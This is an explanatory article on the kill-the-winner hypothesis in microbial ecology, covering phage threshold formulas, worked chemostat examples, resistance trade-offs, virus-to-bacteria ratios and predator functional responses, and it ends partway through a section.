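# Kill-the-winner dynamics: whether enemies hold down the fastest-multiplying population

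## What the kill-the-winner hypothesis claims

The kill-the-winner hypothesis is a proposed explanation in microbial ecology for why no single type of microbe takes over a body of water. According to the hypothesis, viruses and other enemies do the most harm to whichever type is winning the competition for resources, which leaves room for slower types. The winner is the type that would grow fastest without enemies. It need not be the most abundant type, though the two are easily confused. Biologists developed the idea for bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, but the same questions apply to any replicator, meaning anything that makes copies of itself, such as a computer worm or a self-copying machine.

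### The paradox of the plankton

The puzzle behind the hypothesis is older than the interest in marine viruses. Most phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in open water, need light, carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus and small amounts of other elements. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species could coexist on the same resources in water that mixes constantly and offers few separate places to live. The principle of competitive exclusion implies that one species should eventually remain, because the species that can still grow when a nutrient is scarcest draws that nutrient down until its rivals can no longer replace their dead. Competition should also be severe, since enrichment experiments had shown that natural waters run very short of nutrients in summer.

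Hutchinson's preferred answer was that the competition never finishes. If one species needs about as long to replace another as the season takes to change the conditions, the conditions turn in favour of another species before the leader has won. He expected this for organisms whose generations last days or weeks. But he allowed that fast-breeding bacteria in fairly constant surroundings might complete the exclusion before anything changed, so the puzzle is, if anything, harder for bacteria than for the algae he was writing about.

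Hutchinson gave predation one short paragraph and did not consider viruses. He and the ecologist Robert MacArthur had worked out that two competitors can sometimes coexist if a predator limits one of them while the other either escapes that limit or has a different predator. But he doubted that this effect, even combined with mutual help between species, could explain how tens of species coexist. His doubt is fair if the predators are grazers that eat anything of the right size, because keeping tens of competitors in place would take something like tens of predators, each with its own prey.

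### How a phage finds and kills its host

A lytic phage is a particle far smaller than a bacterium, and it cannot move itself. It drifts until it bumps into a cell. If a structure on the phage fits a molecule on the cell's surface, the phage attaches and passes its genetic material inside, and the cell's machinery makes new phages. Eventually the cell bursts, which biologists call lysis. The number of new phages released by one cell is the burst size. Lecture slides from ICTP-SAIFR (2019), a physics institute in São Paulo, give a burst size of hundreds or more. For marine bacteria, *A theoretical analysis of how strain-specific viruses can control microbial species diversity* (Thingstad, Våge and colleagues, 2014) uses a value of 40 and cites a range of 6 to 140. In 1961, the biologist Allan Campbell described such a phage as a "simple predator". It is an unusual predator because a single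 infection can produce 40 new phages, while a bacterium produces only two cells when it divides.

With a burst size of 40, a phage population holds steady if one particle in forty infects a suitable cell before it breaks down, and grows if more do. *Viral Influence on Aquatic Bacterial Communities* (Fuhrman and Schwalbach, 2003) gives decay rates of a few per cent an hour, from sunlight, enzymes and other causes, so the average particle lasts a day or two. Whether one in forty succeeds in that time depends heavily on the density of suitable cells. A phage's threshold abundance is the host density at which it just replaces its losses, and one can calculate it from the burst size, the loss rate and the rate of successful contact.

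Fuhrman and Schwalbach base the hypothesis on the premises that most viruses infect only a narrow range of hosts, typically one species or genus, and that infection is more likely where hosts are dense, because contacts are more frequent. If strain A has 100,000 cells per millilitre and strain B has 100, and each has its own equally infectious phage, a particle of A's phage will meet a suitable cell a thousand times sooner than a particle of B's phage. A's phage therefore multiplies while B's dwindles. The argument is weaker without the narrow host range, because a phage that infected both strains could live off A and kill any B cell it met, so B's rarity would not protect it. Fuhrman and Schwalbach acknowledge that some marine viruses have broad host ranges.

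A cell's risk of infection at any moment depends on how many phages surround it, not on how many other hosts there are. Adding hosts while the number of phages stayed fixed would not raise each cell's risk, and might lower it slightly, because the extra cells would absorb some of the phages. Higher host density raises the risk a phage generation or more later, once successful infections have produced more phages.

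A host's growth rate matters as well as its density. Suttle (2007), in *Marine viruses*, observes that viruses replicate faster when their hosts grow faster, and thinks this feedback would probably prevent the fastest-growing types from dominating. Fuhrman and Schwalbach thought viruses were unlikely to drive a host extinct, because drifting virus particles reach the remaining cells less often as the host becomes rarer. Abedon (2026), in *Killing the Winner (Kill the Winner)*, calls such low host densities numerical refuges.

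### How the hypothesis arose

Until the end of the 1980s, ecologists left viruses out of their descriptions of aquatic food webs, mainly because they had not seen many. There were persuasive signs of abundant viruses in the late 1970s, but it was in 1989 that Bergh and three colleagues reported how many there were in natural waters. Fuhrman and Schwalbach summarise the counts of those years as roughly ten billion viruses per litre, or 10 to 20 times the number of bacteria.

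A virus cannot reproduce without a host, so these high counts raised the question of what the viruses were infecting. Their numbers followed those of bacteria more closely than they followed chlorophyll, which suggested that the main hosts were bacteria rather than algae. Virus particles decay by a few per cent an hour, yet the total stays high, so infected cells had to be replacing them at about the same rate. From this and several other methods, researchers estimated that viruses caused 10 to 50 per cent of bacterial deaths.

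Thingstad and Lignell (1997), in *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate, abundance, diversity*, then modelled how deaths on this scale would affect a community. They considered three nutrients that might limit growth (organic carbon, phosphate and nitrogen) and two causes of death, being eaten by single-celled grazers and viral lysis. In all four classes of model they built, viruses controlled diversity. In two of the four, viruses changed neither the growth rate nor the total abundance of the bacteria. This second result depends heavily on their assumption, made in every model, that grazers fix the total abundance. But it does distinguish the number of bacteria from the mix of types present, which are easy to confuse.

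The phrase "kill the winner" appears in Thingstad's *Elements of a theory for the mechanisms controlling abundance, diversity* (2000). In this model, grazers eat all bacteria alike, while each virus attacks its own host, and the viruses allow the competing species to coexist. A type that takes up nutrients better than its rivals would outgrow them, but its phage multiplies in the extra cells until lysis cancels the advantage. The differences in competitive ability between the bacteria therefore determine how many viruses there are. Thingstad could reproduce the observed ratio of about ten viruses to one bacterium, as well as the 10 to 50 per cent share of bacterial losses caused by viruses. However, both figures describe the whole community, so they don't show which types die.

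Ecologists who study larger organisms already knew this logic. Ehrlich and Gaedke treat killing the winner as the microbial counterpart of keystone predation, in which a predator suppresses the superior competitor and a weaker but better-defended competitor persists alongside it.

### Three claims under one name

Authors have used the phrase for at least three different statements:

- The growth claim is that enemies kill the fastest grower. Våge, Storesund and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Defense Strategies in an Idealized Microbial Food Web under Trade-Off*, take this view: the winner is the organism that would grow fastest without selective losses, and its enemies stop it from using up the limiting resource.

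- The abundance claim is that enemies kill the most abundant type. Fuhrman and Schwalbach put it this way when they say that viruses should preferentially infect the most common hosts.

- The diversity claim is that enemies keep the community diverse, which is what Thingstad set out to explain.

In an algal bloom, all three claims can hold at once. A single species such as *Emiliania huxleyi* grows faster than the rest and becomes the most abundant, its virus spreads through it, the bloom collapses, and other species may take its place. Suttle thinks such blooms are perhaps the best evidence for the hypothesis. In steadier conditions, though, one claim can hold without the others, as an invented example shows.

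Three strains of bacteria compete for phosphate in the same water, and grazers eat all three at the same rate. Each strain has its own phage. The phages have the same burst size and decay at the same rate, but they differ in how readily they infect. Compared with the phage of the strain called Fast, Medium's phage infects its host a tenth as readily and Slow's a hundredth as readily. The better-defended strains grow more slowly, which is the cost of resistance. Once everything has settled, the numbers might look like this (rates are per cent of the strain per day):

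| Strain | Growth | Loss to grazers | Loss to phage | Cells per ml | Cells lysed per ml per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 80 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Medium | 60 | 20 | 40 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Slow | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Growth equals losses in every row, so no strain gains on the others. Host abundance rises tenfold from row to row because a phage that infects a tenth as readily needs ten times as many hosts to replace its losses.

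The growth claim holds. A Fast cell has eight times a Slow cell's risk of lysis, and without the phages Fast would draw down the phosphate and displace the other two strains. The abundance claim fails because Slow, the most abundant strain, has the lowest risk per cell. Slow still makes up about two thirds of the 14,800 cells that burst in each millilitre every day, because there are so many Slow cells. Someone who counted dead cells instead of measuring the risk to each living one would wrongly conclude that the phages kill the most abundant strain at the highest rate.

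Thingstad and colleagues find much the same ordering in a fuller model, where bacteria and phages evolve in turn and each newly resistant strain grows more slowly than the last. Strains become more abundant as they become slower-growing and better defended, except at the earliest step, which can go either way. Suttle suspects that the same pattern holds in the ocean. In his account, SAR11, often the most abundant group of marine bacteria, is probably slow-growing and resistant to viruses, while lysis keeps faster growers such as *Roseobacter* rare. The later discovery of viruses that infect SAR11 has complicated that account.

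The diversity claim can fail even when the growth claim holds. When researchers put one phage and one sensitive strain together in the laboratory, resistant mutants often take over quickly, so a single type still dominates after the phage has killed the original winner. A milder version of this seems to have occurred off Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where Waterbury and Valois studied the photosynthetic bacterium *Synechococcus* and its phages. According to Fuhrman and Schwalbach, the dominant strains tended to be resistant to the phages around them, yet the same genus persisted throughout. The phages had apparently influenced which strains were present without making way for a different genus. A diverse community also does not prove that enemies are responsible, since Hutchinson's changing seasons might produce one as well.

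Part of the trouble is that the early models dealt in "host groups", and Thingstad and colleagues point out that nobody had really specified whether these were species or strains. They favour strains, because defences against viruses vary a great deal within a species. The choice matters because if phages hold each of a hundred strains of one species at 1,000 cells per millilitre, the species has 100,000 cells per millilitre and looks as if it has escaped control, even though none of its strains has.

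### Density dependence and frequency dependence

Density dependence is a change in each individual's risk of death as its population becomes denser, whereas frequency dependence is a change in that risk as its type becomes a larger share of the community. Suppose a phage needs 1,000 hosts per millilitre to replace its losses. If its host makes up 1 per cent of a community of a million cells per millilitre, there are 10,000 hosts per millilitre and the phage will increase. If its host makes up all of a community of 500 cells per millilitre, the host is below the threshold and the phage will decline. The host's share predicts the outcome poorly in both cases because a drifting phage's chance of meeting a host depends on the number of suitable cells within reach, not on their percentage.

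Abedon defines killing the winner as a form of frequency-dependent selection, while Fuhrman and Schwalbach derive it from density-dependent infection. The two descriptions agree when something other than infection fixes the size of the whole community, as grazers do in Thingstad and Lignell's models, because a type can then increase its share only by becoming denser. But they differ if the total changes. For example, diluting seawater tenfold with sterile water leaves each type's share the same but cuts its density to a tenth, so some phages may no longer find enough hosts.

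Other enemies respond directly to a prey type's share of the total. Some predators, unlike phages, learn to concentrate on whichever prey they meet most often, so they spare a rare type even when it is dense enough to sustain them.

### What to ask about a given replicator

Anyone who has to judge whether enemies will hold down a particular fast-multiplying population will need answers to five questions.

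- How many survivors does the enemy allow? In the table above phages limit all three strains, one at 1,000 cells per millilitre and another at 100,000. If 100,000 is already too many, it is little comfort that an enemy is in control.

- Does the enemy arrive in time? The table describes a settled state. A population that multiplies quickly may exhaust its resources, or do whatever harm it is going to do, before its enemies have caught up.

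- What do the measurements show? The useful ones give the risk of death per individual, type by type, together with growth rates. Total deaths and total numbers of enemies can mislead, as the Slow strain illustrates.

- What lets the population escape? It may be resistant, or its enemies may already be killing as fast as they can. Some viruses lie dormant in the host's genome and let the host copy them, a state called lysogeny, which figures in a rival account of why abundant hosts survive.

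- Does the enemy multiply on its prey, or does it choose its targets? A phage becomes more numerous because its host has, and it can do little about a host that is still rare. People defending a network against a computer worm can go after the first few copies, if they notice them. They can also overlook a worm that has already spread widely, and nothing in the worm's abundance automatically produces more defenders.

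## Calculating how many hosts a virus leaves alive

Once a community has reached a steady state, we need only the gains and losses of hosts and phages to calculate how many hosts a phage leaves alive. The main, counterintuitive result is that a host's growth rate has no direct effect on its final abundance.

### One host and its phage

Let H be the number of hosts per litre and V the number of their phages. The hosts divide at a rate μ, and grazers eat them at a rate g, which is the same for every strain. Infections depend on both densities, and the adsorption coefficient, β, converts these into a number of infections per hour. This gives:

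*Change in hosts per hour = μH − gH − βHV*

Each infection removes one phage from the water and releases m new ones, where m is the burst size. Free phages also break down at a rate δ, so:

*Change in phages per hour = mβHV − βHV − δV*

In a steady state both changes are zero. Setting the second line to zero and dividing by V gives (m − 1)βH = δ, and therefore:

*H = δ / ((m − 1)β)*

Setting the first line to zero and dividing by H gives:

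*V = (μ − g) / β*

The formula for H gives the threshold abundance, which depends only on how well the phage finds, infects and multiplies in its host. The host's growth rate appears only in the formula for V, so a faster-growing host ends up with more phages but is no more abundant. Mitarai, Marantos and Sneppen (2023), in *Sustainable Diversity of Phage-Bacteria Systems*, trace this result to Campbell's 1961 work, which long predates the term "kill the winner".

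### A worked example

Thingstad and colleagues put numbers into the formula for a chemostat, a culture vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow of culture. The outflow takes the place of the grazers. It removes a tenth of the contents per hour, phages included, and the phages also decay at 0.012 per hour, so their total loss rate is 0.112. With a burst size of 40 and an adsorption coefficient of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ litres per hour, the host settles at

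*0.112 / (39 × 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 19 million cells per litre,*

or 19,000 per millilitre. The phosphate in the inflow could support 400 million cells per litre, so the phage holds its host to about a twentieth of what the resources allow.

The adsorption coefficient can be read as the volume of water that one phage effectively searches in an hour. With 19 million hosts per litre, a phage has about a 0.3 per cent chance per hour of infecting one and an 11 per cent chance of washing out or breaking down. One phage in forty therefore infects a host, which is the success rate the phages need.

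The figure of 19 million does not apply to the sea, because most of the phage loss in the example comes from the outflow. If decay were the only loss, the same phage would hold its host to about 2 million cells per litre. The result also depends on burst size. Over the range of 6 to 140 that Thingstad and colleagues cite, the chemostat figure would fall from about 150 million to 5 million. Although the formula is exact, a rough estimate of burst size therefore gives only a rough estimate of how many hosts survive.

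The next table shows the effect of changing one property of the host at a time. The growth rates are invented, and the other values come from the example.

| Host | Hosts per litre | Phages per litre |
|---|---|---|
| Grows at 0.2 per hour | 19 million | 670 million |
| Grows at 0.3 per hour instead | 19 million | 1,300 million |
| Yields 20 phages per cell instead of 40 | 39 million | 670 million |
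| Is half as easy to infect | 38 million | 1,300 million |

A host becomes abundant by being harder to infect or by yielding fewer phages when it bursts. If it became about 21 times harder to infect, the threshold would rise above the 400 million cells the phosphate can support, and the phage would die out.

Growth rate can still matter indirectly. Mitarai and colleagues cite several experiments in which phages produced fewer offspring in slowly growing hosts, and they found that the phage λ attaches much less readily to metabolically inactive cells. So m and β may both fall as growth slows. A host that yields 10 phages instead of 40 has a threshold more than four times as high, so phages would hold fast growers to lower densities than slow ones even if their defences were identical. The basic model leaves out this effect, so it probably understates how strongly phages suppress fast growers.

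### Grazers set the total and phages set the shares

In a chemostat, the phosphate supply limits the total number of bacteria. In the sea, grazers are usually assumed to limit it, and *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* (Thingstad, Pree and colleagues, 2015) explains how. Small single-celled flagellates eat the bacteria, and larger ciliates eat the flagellates. For their numbers to hold steady, the flagellates must catch enough bacteria to replace their losses to ciliates. This fixes the number of bacteria at a level proportional to the number of ciliates. As before, the bacteria's growth rate doesn't affect this level, because the density of the prey depends on what the predator needs to replace its losses.

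Korytowski and Smith (2018) put grazers and phages into one model in *Permanence and Stability of a Kill the Winner Model in Marine Ecology*. The model has any number of bacterial strains, a separate phage for each strain except one, and a grazer that eats all the strains alike. At the steady state, each phage holds its host at the threshold, the grazer fixes the total, and the resistant strain, which has no phage, makes up the rest. Suppose that grazers hold the total at 1 million cells per millilitre and that phages hold 20 strains at 19,000 each. Those strains add up to 380,000, so the resistant strain has 620,000. If ten more phage-limited strains with the same threshold arrived, the total would stay at 1 million and the resistant strain would fall to 430,000.

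The resistant strain must grow the slowest. If it grew faster than another strain, it would outcompete that strain even with no phage present. The resistant strain loses cells only to grazing, and its gains and losses balance, so its growth rate sets the grazing rate. Every other strain grows faster than it is grazed, and its phage kills the excess. The number of phages therefore depends on how much faster the phage-limited strains grow than the resistant one.

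Treating grazers and phages separately is a simplification, because a grazer that eats an infected cell also destroys the phages inside it. Miki and Yamamura (2005), in *Intraguild predation reduces bacterial species richness and loosens the viral loop*, call this "the killer of the winner". The formula for H shows why it might reduce the number of species. If some infected cells are eaten before they burst, the average infection yields fewer phages, so each threshold rises and fewer types fit within the same total.

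### How resistance builds up step by step

So far we have assumed that the resistant strain is already present. Thingstad and colleagues also describe how it could arise, starting from a single clone that has reached the ceiling of 400 million cells per litre.

1. A phage arrives and cuts the clone to 19 million. About 95 per cent of the phosphate is now going unused.

2. A resistant mutant can live on that phosphate even if resistance slows it down. In the example its maximum growth rate is 0.9 per hour, against 1.0 for the parent. It multiplies until it has taken up nearly all the spare phosphate, at about 380 million cells.

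3. The parent persists beside it. The resistant strain needs a slightly higher phosphate concentration to keep pace with the outflow, and at that concentration the parent grows a little faster than the outflow removes it. The phage kills the surplus. Bohannan and Lenski found this pairing of a phage-limited strain with a nutrient-limited one in their chemostats.

4. The 380 million resistant cells are now a large supply of hosts for any mutant phage that can infect them. When one appears, it cuts the resistant strain to about 11 million. Phosphate is again going unused, and a second resistant mutant can grow.

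Each round ties up a little more phosphate in strains that phages limit, leaving less for the next mutant. The process stops when the latest resistant strain is too rare to support a new phage, which in this example happens after about 20 strains. It could also stop because the accumulated mutations slow growth too much. If each mutation cuts the maximum growth rate by a tenth, the strain after the twenty-first mutation can grow only just fast enough to replace the cells lost in the outflow.

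Arms races like this run over days to weeks in the laboratory. Thingstad and colleagues acknowledge in their 2015 paper that how long one would take to finish is unknown. They also point out that the scheme treats each species as if it evolved alone. In a real community, every competing species could use the spare phosphate, and the abundant resistant strain would be vulnerable to mutants of many phages.

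### Nested infection

A mutant phage that can infect the newest strain most likely descends from a phage that could infect that strain's parent, and it may still infect some of the older strains. If every new phage can still infect all the earlier hosts, then all the phages infect the original host, all but the first infect the second host, and only the newest phage infects the newest susceptible host. Ecologists call this a nested pattern.

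A similar pattern is common in real collections. Jover, Cortez and Weitz (2013), in *Mechanisms of Multi-strain Coexistence in Host-Phage Systems with Nested Infection Networks*, cite a re-analysis, done with collaborators, of 38 studies that tested which phages infect which bacteria. Nesting was common, though seldom perfect. This is only moderate support for the arms race, because in some of the studies the pattern appeared only when researchers tested phages against bacteria from a different stage of a laboratory experiment, with which they had never lived.

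Nesting seems to make coexistence harder, because the original host is exposed to every phage and the original phage has to share its only host with all the others. Jover and colleagues found that all the hosts and phages can still persist if two trade-offs hold. To see why, suppose a specialist phage infects only a strain called Open and needs 10,000 Open cells per millilitre to replace its losses. A broader phage infects both Open and a better-defended strain called Guarded, but it needs 15,000 cells per millilitre, of either strain. The specialist holds Open at 10,000, which leaves the broader phage 5,000 hosts short, so Guarded settles at 5,000.

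If the broader phage needed only 8,000 cells, it would hold the two hosts to a combined 8,000 and the specialist would die out. So for both kinds to persist, phages with a broad host range must be less efficient than specialists. Because both phages infect Open and only one infects Guarded, Open will persist only if it grows faster. The original model, with one phage per host, needed neither trade-off among the strains that have phages.

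A host's abundance therefore depends on the difference between the numbers of cells that two phages need. If the broader phage needed 10,100 cells, Guarded would settle at 100, and if it needed 100,000, Guarded would settle at 90,000. The only change in Guarded itself would be which phages can infect it, and how well.

### Do resistant bacteria really grow more slowly?

The outcome depends heavily on how much resistance slows a host's growth. If a mutant became fully resistant without growing more slowly, the sensitive strain would have no growth advantage to make up for lysis. It would decline until its phage could no longer persist, leaving the resistant strain dominant and almost no phages.

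Jover and colleagues collect measurements of how resistance to viruses affects bacteria. Lenski tested 20 mutants of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that resisted the phage T4, and all 20 competed less well than their parent. The evidence that resistance brings a disadvantage is weaker for marine bacteria. Lennon and colleagues found a disadvantage in 11 of 22 resistant strains of *Synechococcus*, and Avrani and colleagues found that 11 of 23 resistant mutants of *Prochlorococcus*, a related photosynthetic bacterium, grew significantly more slowly than their parent. So about half the marine mutants seemed to gain resistance without a disadvantage, at least in growth.

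A finding about Avrani's resistant *Prochlorococcus* partly resolves what looks like a serious problem for a theory of the sea. The resistant cells were more vulnerable to other phages they had not evolved with, a disadvantage that would never show up in a culture containing only one phage. If this is common, growth measurements underestimate the disadvantage of resistance in the sea, and a model with a fixed growth penalty for each mutation leaves out a good part of what limits resistant strains.

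The other trade-off has better support in the one case that Jover and colleagues describe. Duffy and colleagues studied 30 phages that had evolved a broader host range, and 28 of them did significantly worse on their original host.

### Why a species can be abundant although phages limit its strains

If each phage recognises a single strain, the formula for H gives the limit on each strain, and a whole species is limited only by the size of the community. A species' abundance then depends on how many strains it can establish and how many cells each strain has. Thingstad and colleagues show that a species can establish many strains if it competes well and loses little growth with each mutation, while the effectiveness of its defences determines how many cells each strain has.

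The 2015 paper by Thingstad and colleagues uses three invented species, named after colours, as an example. In each, phages hold the undefended parent strain at 10,000 cells per millilitre. The species differ in how much a resistance mutation slows growth and how much protection it gives. The index in the table is the growth rate given up per unit of protection, so a low number means that a strain loses little growth for the protection it gains. The numbers of strains are calculated from the published formula.

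| Species | Growth lost per mutation | Infectivity lost by phages per mutation | Index | Strains | Cells per ml | Share of community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 5 | 36,000 | 10% |
| Grey | 15% | 30% | 0.35 | 10 | 300,000 | 86% |
| Red | 30% | 10% | 1.2 | 4 | 14,000 | 4% |

Grey dominates, although Blue has the highest maximum growth rate and both Blue and Red are better at taking up scarce phosphate. Each mutation slows Grey's growth only slightly, so it can accumulate nine before it grows too slowly to offset grazing. The mutations are also effective defences, so each strain after the first mutant is about 40 per cent more abundant than the one before. Grey's slowest-growing strain alone has about 92,000 cells per millilitre, nearly twice as many as Blue and Red together.

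A larger trial gave a similar result. In their 2014 paper, Thingstad and colleagues assigned random traits to 13 species and let them compete. Four failed to establish. Among the rest, the index accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in abundance, and the dominant species was only a moderately good competitor.

Phages can therefore be common in an abundant species without having failed to control their hosts, which is one way to interpret the discovery of viruses that infect SAR11. Most surveys also cannot test the model directly, because they identify bacteria by the gene for 16S rRNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery, and strains of one species usually share the same version of it. Thingstad and colleagues suggest that this is partly why attempts to confirm or refute the hypothesis have been inconclusive.

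However, this argument means that no pattern of species abundance can count against the hypothesis. A rare species would count as evidence of phage control, and an abundant one might simply have many strains that phages control, so a fair test has to distinguish strains.

The distinction can matter more to someone worried about a particular population than to a theorist. A pathogen or a nuisance alga may do its damage as a species, in which case the relevant number is the sum of the thresholds for all the strains it can sustain, not just the threshold for one.

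### What mathematicians have proved, and under what assumptions

A steady state is of little use if the community never gets near it. Korytowski and Smith proved that their model with grazers has only one steady state in which every population survives, and that it is stable against small disturbances. It exists if the resistant strain, which has no phage, is the slowest grower, the phage-limited strains together fall short of the total that the grazer needs, and the resistant strain grows fast enough to make up the difference.

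They also proved that the model community is "permanent" and that each population's long-run average equals its steady-state value. Permanent means that whatever nonzero numbers the populations start with, each eventually stays above some fixed positive level. Because of the result about averages, the formula for H gives the right average even if the populations never stop oscillating. The oscillations may well continue forever. Korytowski and Smith thought endless cycles would require an unlikely coincidence between the rhythms of the different host-phage pairs, but one of their simulations, with three bacteria and two phages, was still swinging widely after a million units of time. They had not chosen its parameters to be realistic.

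Models of nested infection give different results depending on how they treat crowding. Korytowski and Smith report that if the trade-offs hold, every community in their model converges on the steady state. In simulations by Jover and colleagues, where the same trade-offs held, some communities converged and others cycled indefinitely. Crowding takes the same amount off every strain's growth rate in the first model, but takes more off the fast growers in the second. Whether a real community settles down may thus depend on how crowding affects each strain's growth, which few experiments measure.

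All of these results also rest on assumptions about the populations and the water they live in.

The equations assume very large populations, so they treat density as a continuous quantity that can become arbitrarily small. A population that persists in the equations might fall to a thousandth of a cell during every cycle, a level at which a real population would be extinct. Xue and Goldenfeld (2017), in *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model*, simulated ten pairs of bacterial and phage strains as whole individuals. All ten pairs returned to the steady state after a disturbance in the continuous equations, but in the simulation of individuals, bacterial strains died out by chance, their phages died out without hosts, and every bacterial strain was gone within roughly a hundred generations.

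But the steady state in that simulation is only about 25 cells per strain, compared with 19 million per litre in the chemostat example. *Dynamics of immune memory and learning in bacterial communities* suggests, from simulations of a related model, that chance extinction eventually happens but may take extremely long in large populations. The danger is therefore much greater for a strain in a small, isolated pocket of water than for one spread through a bay.

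Xue and Goldenfeld prevented the collapse by letting bacteria and phages mutate into neighbouring strains, which replaced the strains that had died out. But all the strains stayed near the steady state only at high mutation rates, and in the case they show, bacteria mutate about as often as they divide. In the sea, immigration from the surrounding water, which their model leaves out, seems more likely to prevent the collapse.

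Nested infection relaxes the rule of one phage per host, but only in an orderly way. If phages can infect several species in any combination, the fastest-growing species may die out. Suppose two species share a phage and each loses 0.1 per hour to grazing. The faster one grows at 0.3 per hour and the slower at 0.2, so they can withstand phage killing of up to 0.2 and 0.1 per hour respectively. If the faster species is also ten times easier to infect, phages that kill the slower species at 0.1 per hour kill the faster one at 1.0 per hour, five times what it can withstand. Mitarai and colleagues call this eliminating the winner. In their simulations, where new species and phages kept arriving with random infection links, even hosts with very high growth rates sometimes vanished. Strains did not stay at very large populations for long, and populations of about a tenth of the carrying capacity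 or less lasted longer.

The rule can fail in the other direction too. In the basic model, two phages cannot live on one host indefinitely, because the phage with the lower threshold will reduce the host population below what the other needs. But *Diverse phage communities are maintained stably on a clonal bacterial host* reports experiments in which two or more phage species always coexisted on a single strain of *E. coli*. The cells were genetically identical but grew in different ways, which different phages exploited, so the formula may need to be applied to groups smaller than a strain.

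The term βHV assumes good mixing, so that any phage may meet any host. In a colony, the cells at the surface absorb the phages and shield the interior, which keeps growing. Mitarai, Sneppen and co-workers exposed *E. coli* colonies of different sizes to a phage and found that only those with more than about 100,000 cells when the phage first attacked survived and kept growing. Crowding therefore protects bacteria in a large enough colony, although it endangers them in a well-mixed flask. This makes the formula for H unsuitable for biofilms, the layers of bacteria that grow on surfaces, and for other dense clumps.

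The calculation gives the steady state a population ends at, or at best its long-run average. It doesn't show how high the population climbs before its phages are numerous enough to stop its growth.

### What virus-to-bacteria ratios can confirm

The ratio of viruses to bacteria is probably the easiest of the model's predictions to check. Thingstad found that the model matched a ratio of about ten and lysis causing 10 to 50 per cent of bacterial losses, but this match is weak evidence that phages kill the winner.

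The reason lies in the second equation of the basic model. In a steady state phages appear as fast as they decay, whichever bacteria they come from. Adding up all the strains gives:

*Phages per bacterium = (m − 1) × share of bacteria lysed per hour / δ*

With a burst size of 40, phage decay of 3 per cent an hour and a ratio of ten, the formula requires phages to lyse about 0.8 per cent of the bacteria every hour, or 18 per cent a day. If bacteria divide about once a day, that is roughly a quarter of their losses, which is within the 10 to 50 per cent range. Either observation can therefore be roughly calculated from the other, given the burst size, the decay rate and the growth rate. The formula does not depend on which phages infect which bacteria, so a single phage that killed every strain at the same rate would give the same ratio as a hundred specialists that kept the winners down.

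The ratio can still show when viruses are too scarce to hold down a fast-growing population. If there were only one virus for every ten bacteria, the same arithmetic would put lysis at about 0.2 per cent of the bacteria a day, which would be far too little.

A change in the ratio is also hard to interpret. *Linking internal and external bacterial community control gives mechanistic framework* (2016) notes that more than 25 years of measurements had not produced a generally accepted theory of the ratio, and proposes one based on the kill-the-winner model. In this theory, grazers set the number of bacteria, and differences in growth between the strains set the number of viruses. The ratio might therefore rise because grazing has reduced the bacteria or because the strains' growth rates have spread further apart, and we cannot tell which from the ratio alone.

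The model does help explain the old puzzle of why simple laboratory cultures tend to end up with resistant bacteria and few phages, while natural waters have many phages and many susceptible bacteria. Thingstad and colleagues attribute the difference to the stage of the arms race. Early on, one resistant strain dominates and few phages have anything to infect. Later, phages limit nearly every strain. In their example, the ratio rises from 1.65 phages per bacterium after the first resistant mutant to 58 at the end.

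The early figure may be too high. It is based on 660 million phages per litre, the number needed if the parent outgrows the mutant by 0.1 per hour, which is the difference between their maximum growth rates. But neither strain grows near its maximum in the chemostat. At the phosphate concentration where the mutant just keeps up with the outflow, the paper's own growth formula gives a difference of only about 0.001 per hour. About 7.5 million phages would then be enough, or one for every 50 bacteria. The explanation of the puzzle still holds with this correction, and the contrast between the two stages becomes sharper. But an observed ratio of ten gives the model little support, because the model allows anything from well under one phage per bacterium to 58, depending on the stage of the arms race.

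Ratios for individual strains would be much more informative. In the three-strain table of the previous section, Slow's phage would be the most numerous, with 12.5 times as many particles as Fast's, because it infects so poorly that killing even a tenth of the strain a day takes a great many particles. Counting the phages of each type would therefore wrongly suggest that Slow was hit hardest. Counting phages per host cell would correctly identify Fast, which would have eight times as many as Slow, exactly in proportion to its higher risk of lysis.

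## Calculating whether enemies catch up with fast growth

A population reaches its steady state once its enemies have caught up with it. Whether they catch up soon enough depends on what raises each individual's risk of death as the population grows, and on how long that rise takes.

### Crowding alone does not raise the risk

The usual starting point is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published independently in the 1920s. Let N be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

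*Change in prey per day = rN − aNP*

*Change in predators per day = eaNP − dP*

Without predators, the prey multiply at a rate r. The predators search at a rate a, gain e new predators for each prey they eat, and die at a rate d. The one-host phage model has the same form, where r is the host's growth rate minus its loss rate from grazing, e is the burst size minus one, and d is the phages' loss rate, previously written δ.

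If P predators each search a fraction a of the area a day, they kill aNP of the N prey, so each prey's daily risk is aP. As with phages, this risk depends on the number of enemies and not on the number of prey. If ten predators each search 1 per cent of the area a day, the daily risk is about 10 per cent. Prey populations that grow faster than that will increase without limit and slower ones will die out, however common they are.

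So the risk rises only if the number of predators rises or if each predator hunts differently when prey are common. Ecologists call a change in the number of predators a numerical response. Predators can become more numerous by breeding or by gathering from elsewhere, and gathering is usually faster because it doesn't have to wait for a new generation. *Functional and Numerical Response* recommends choosing predators that gather strongly for the biological control of insect pests, since others would fail to suppress the pest. But gathering only moves predators around, so it can't help against prey that have become common everywhere. Phages drift and can't gather, so they can increase only by multiplying.

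### Which functional response makes common prey riskier

The Lotka–Volterra equations also assume that predators have limitless appetites. A functional response describes how many prey one predator kills at each prey density. The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished three shapes it can take. In the formulas below, h is the handling time, the time a predator needs to subdue and eat one prey.

| Type | Prey killed per predator per day | Each prey's risk as prey become denser |
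|---|---|---|
| I | aN, up to a fixed maximum | Constant, then falls |
| II | aN / (1 + ahN) | Falls from the start |
| III | aN² / (1 + ahN²) | Rises until N = 1/√(ah), then falls |

*A modeling study of predator–prey interaction propounding honest signals and cues* (2020) derives the type II formula from a time budget. A predator that kills f prey a day spends a fraction fh of the day handling them and has 1 − fh left for searching. Its kill rate is therefore f = aN(1 − fh), and solving for f gives the formula. Type III replaces N with a higher power, here N². This suits predators that hunt a type of prey inefficiently until they have met it often enough to learn how.

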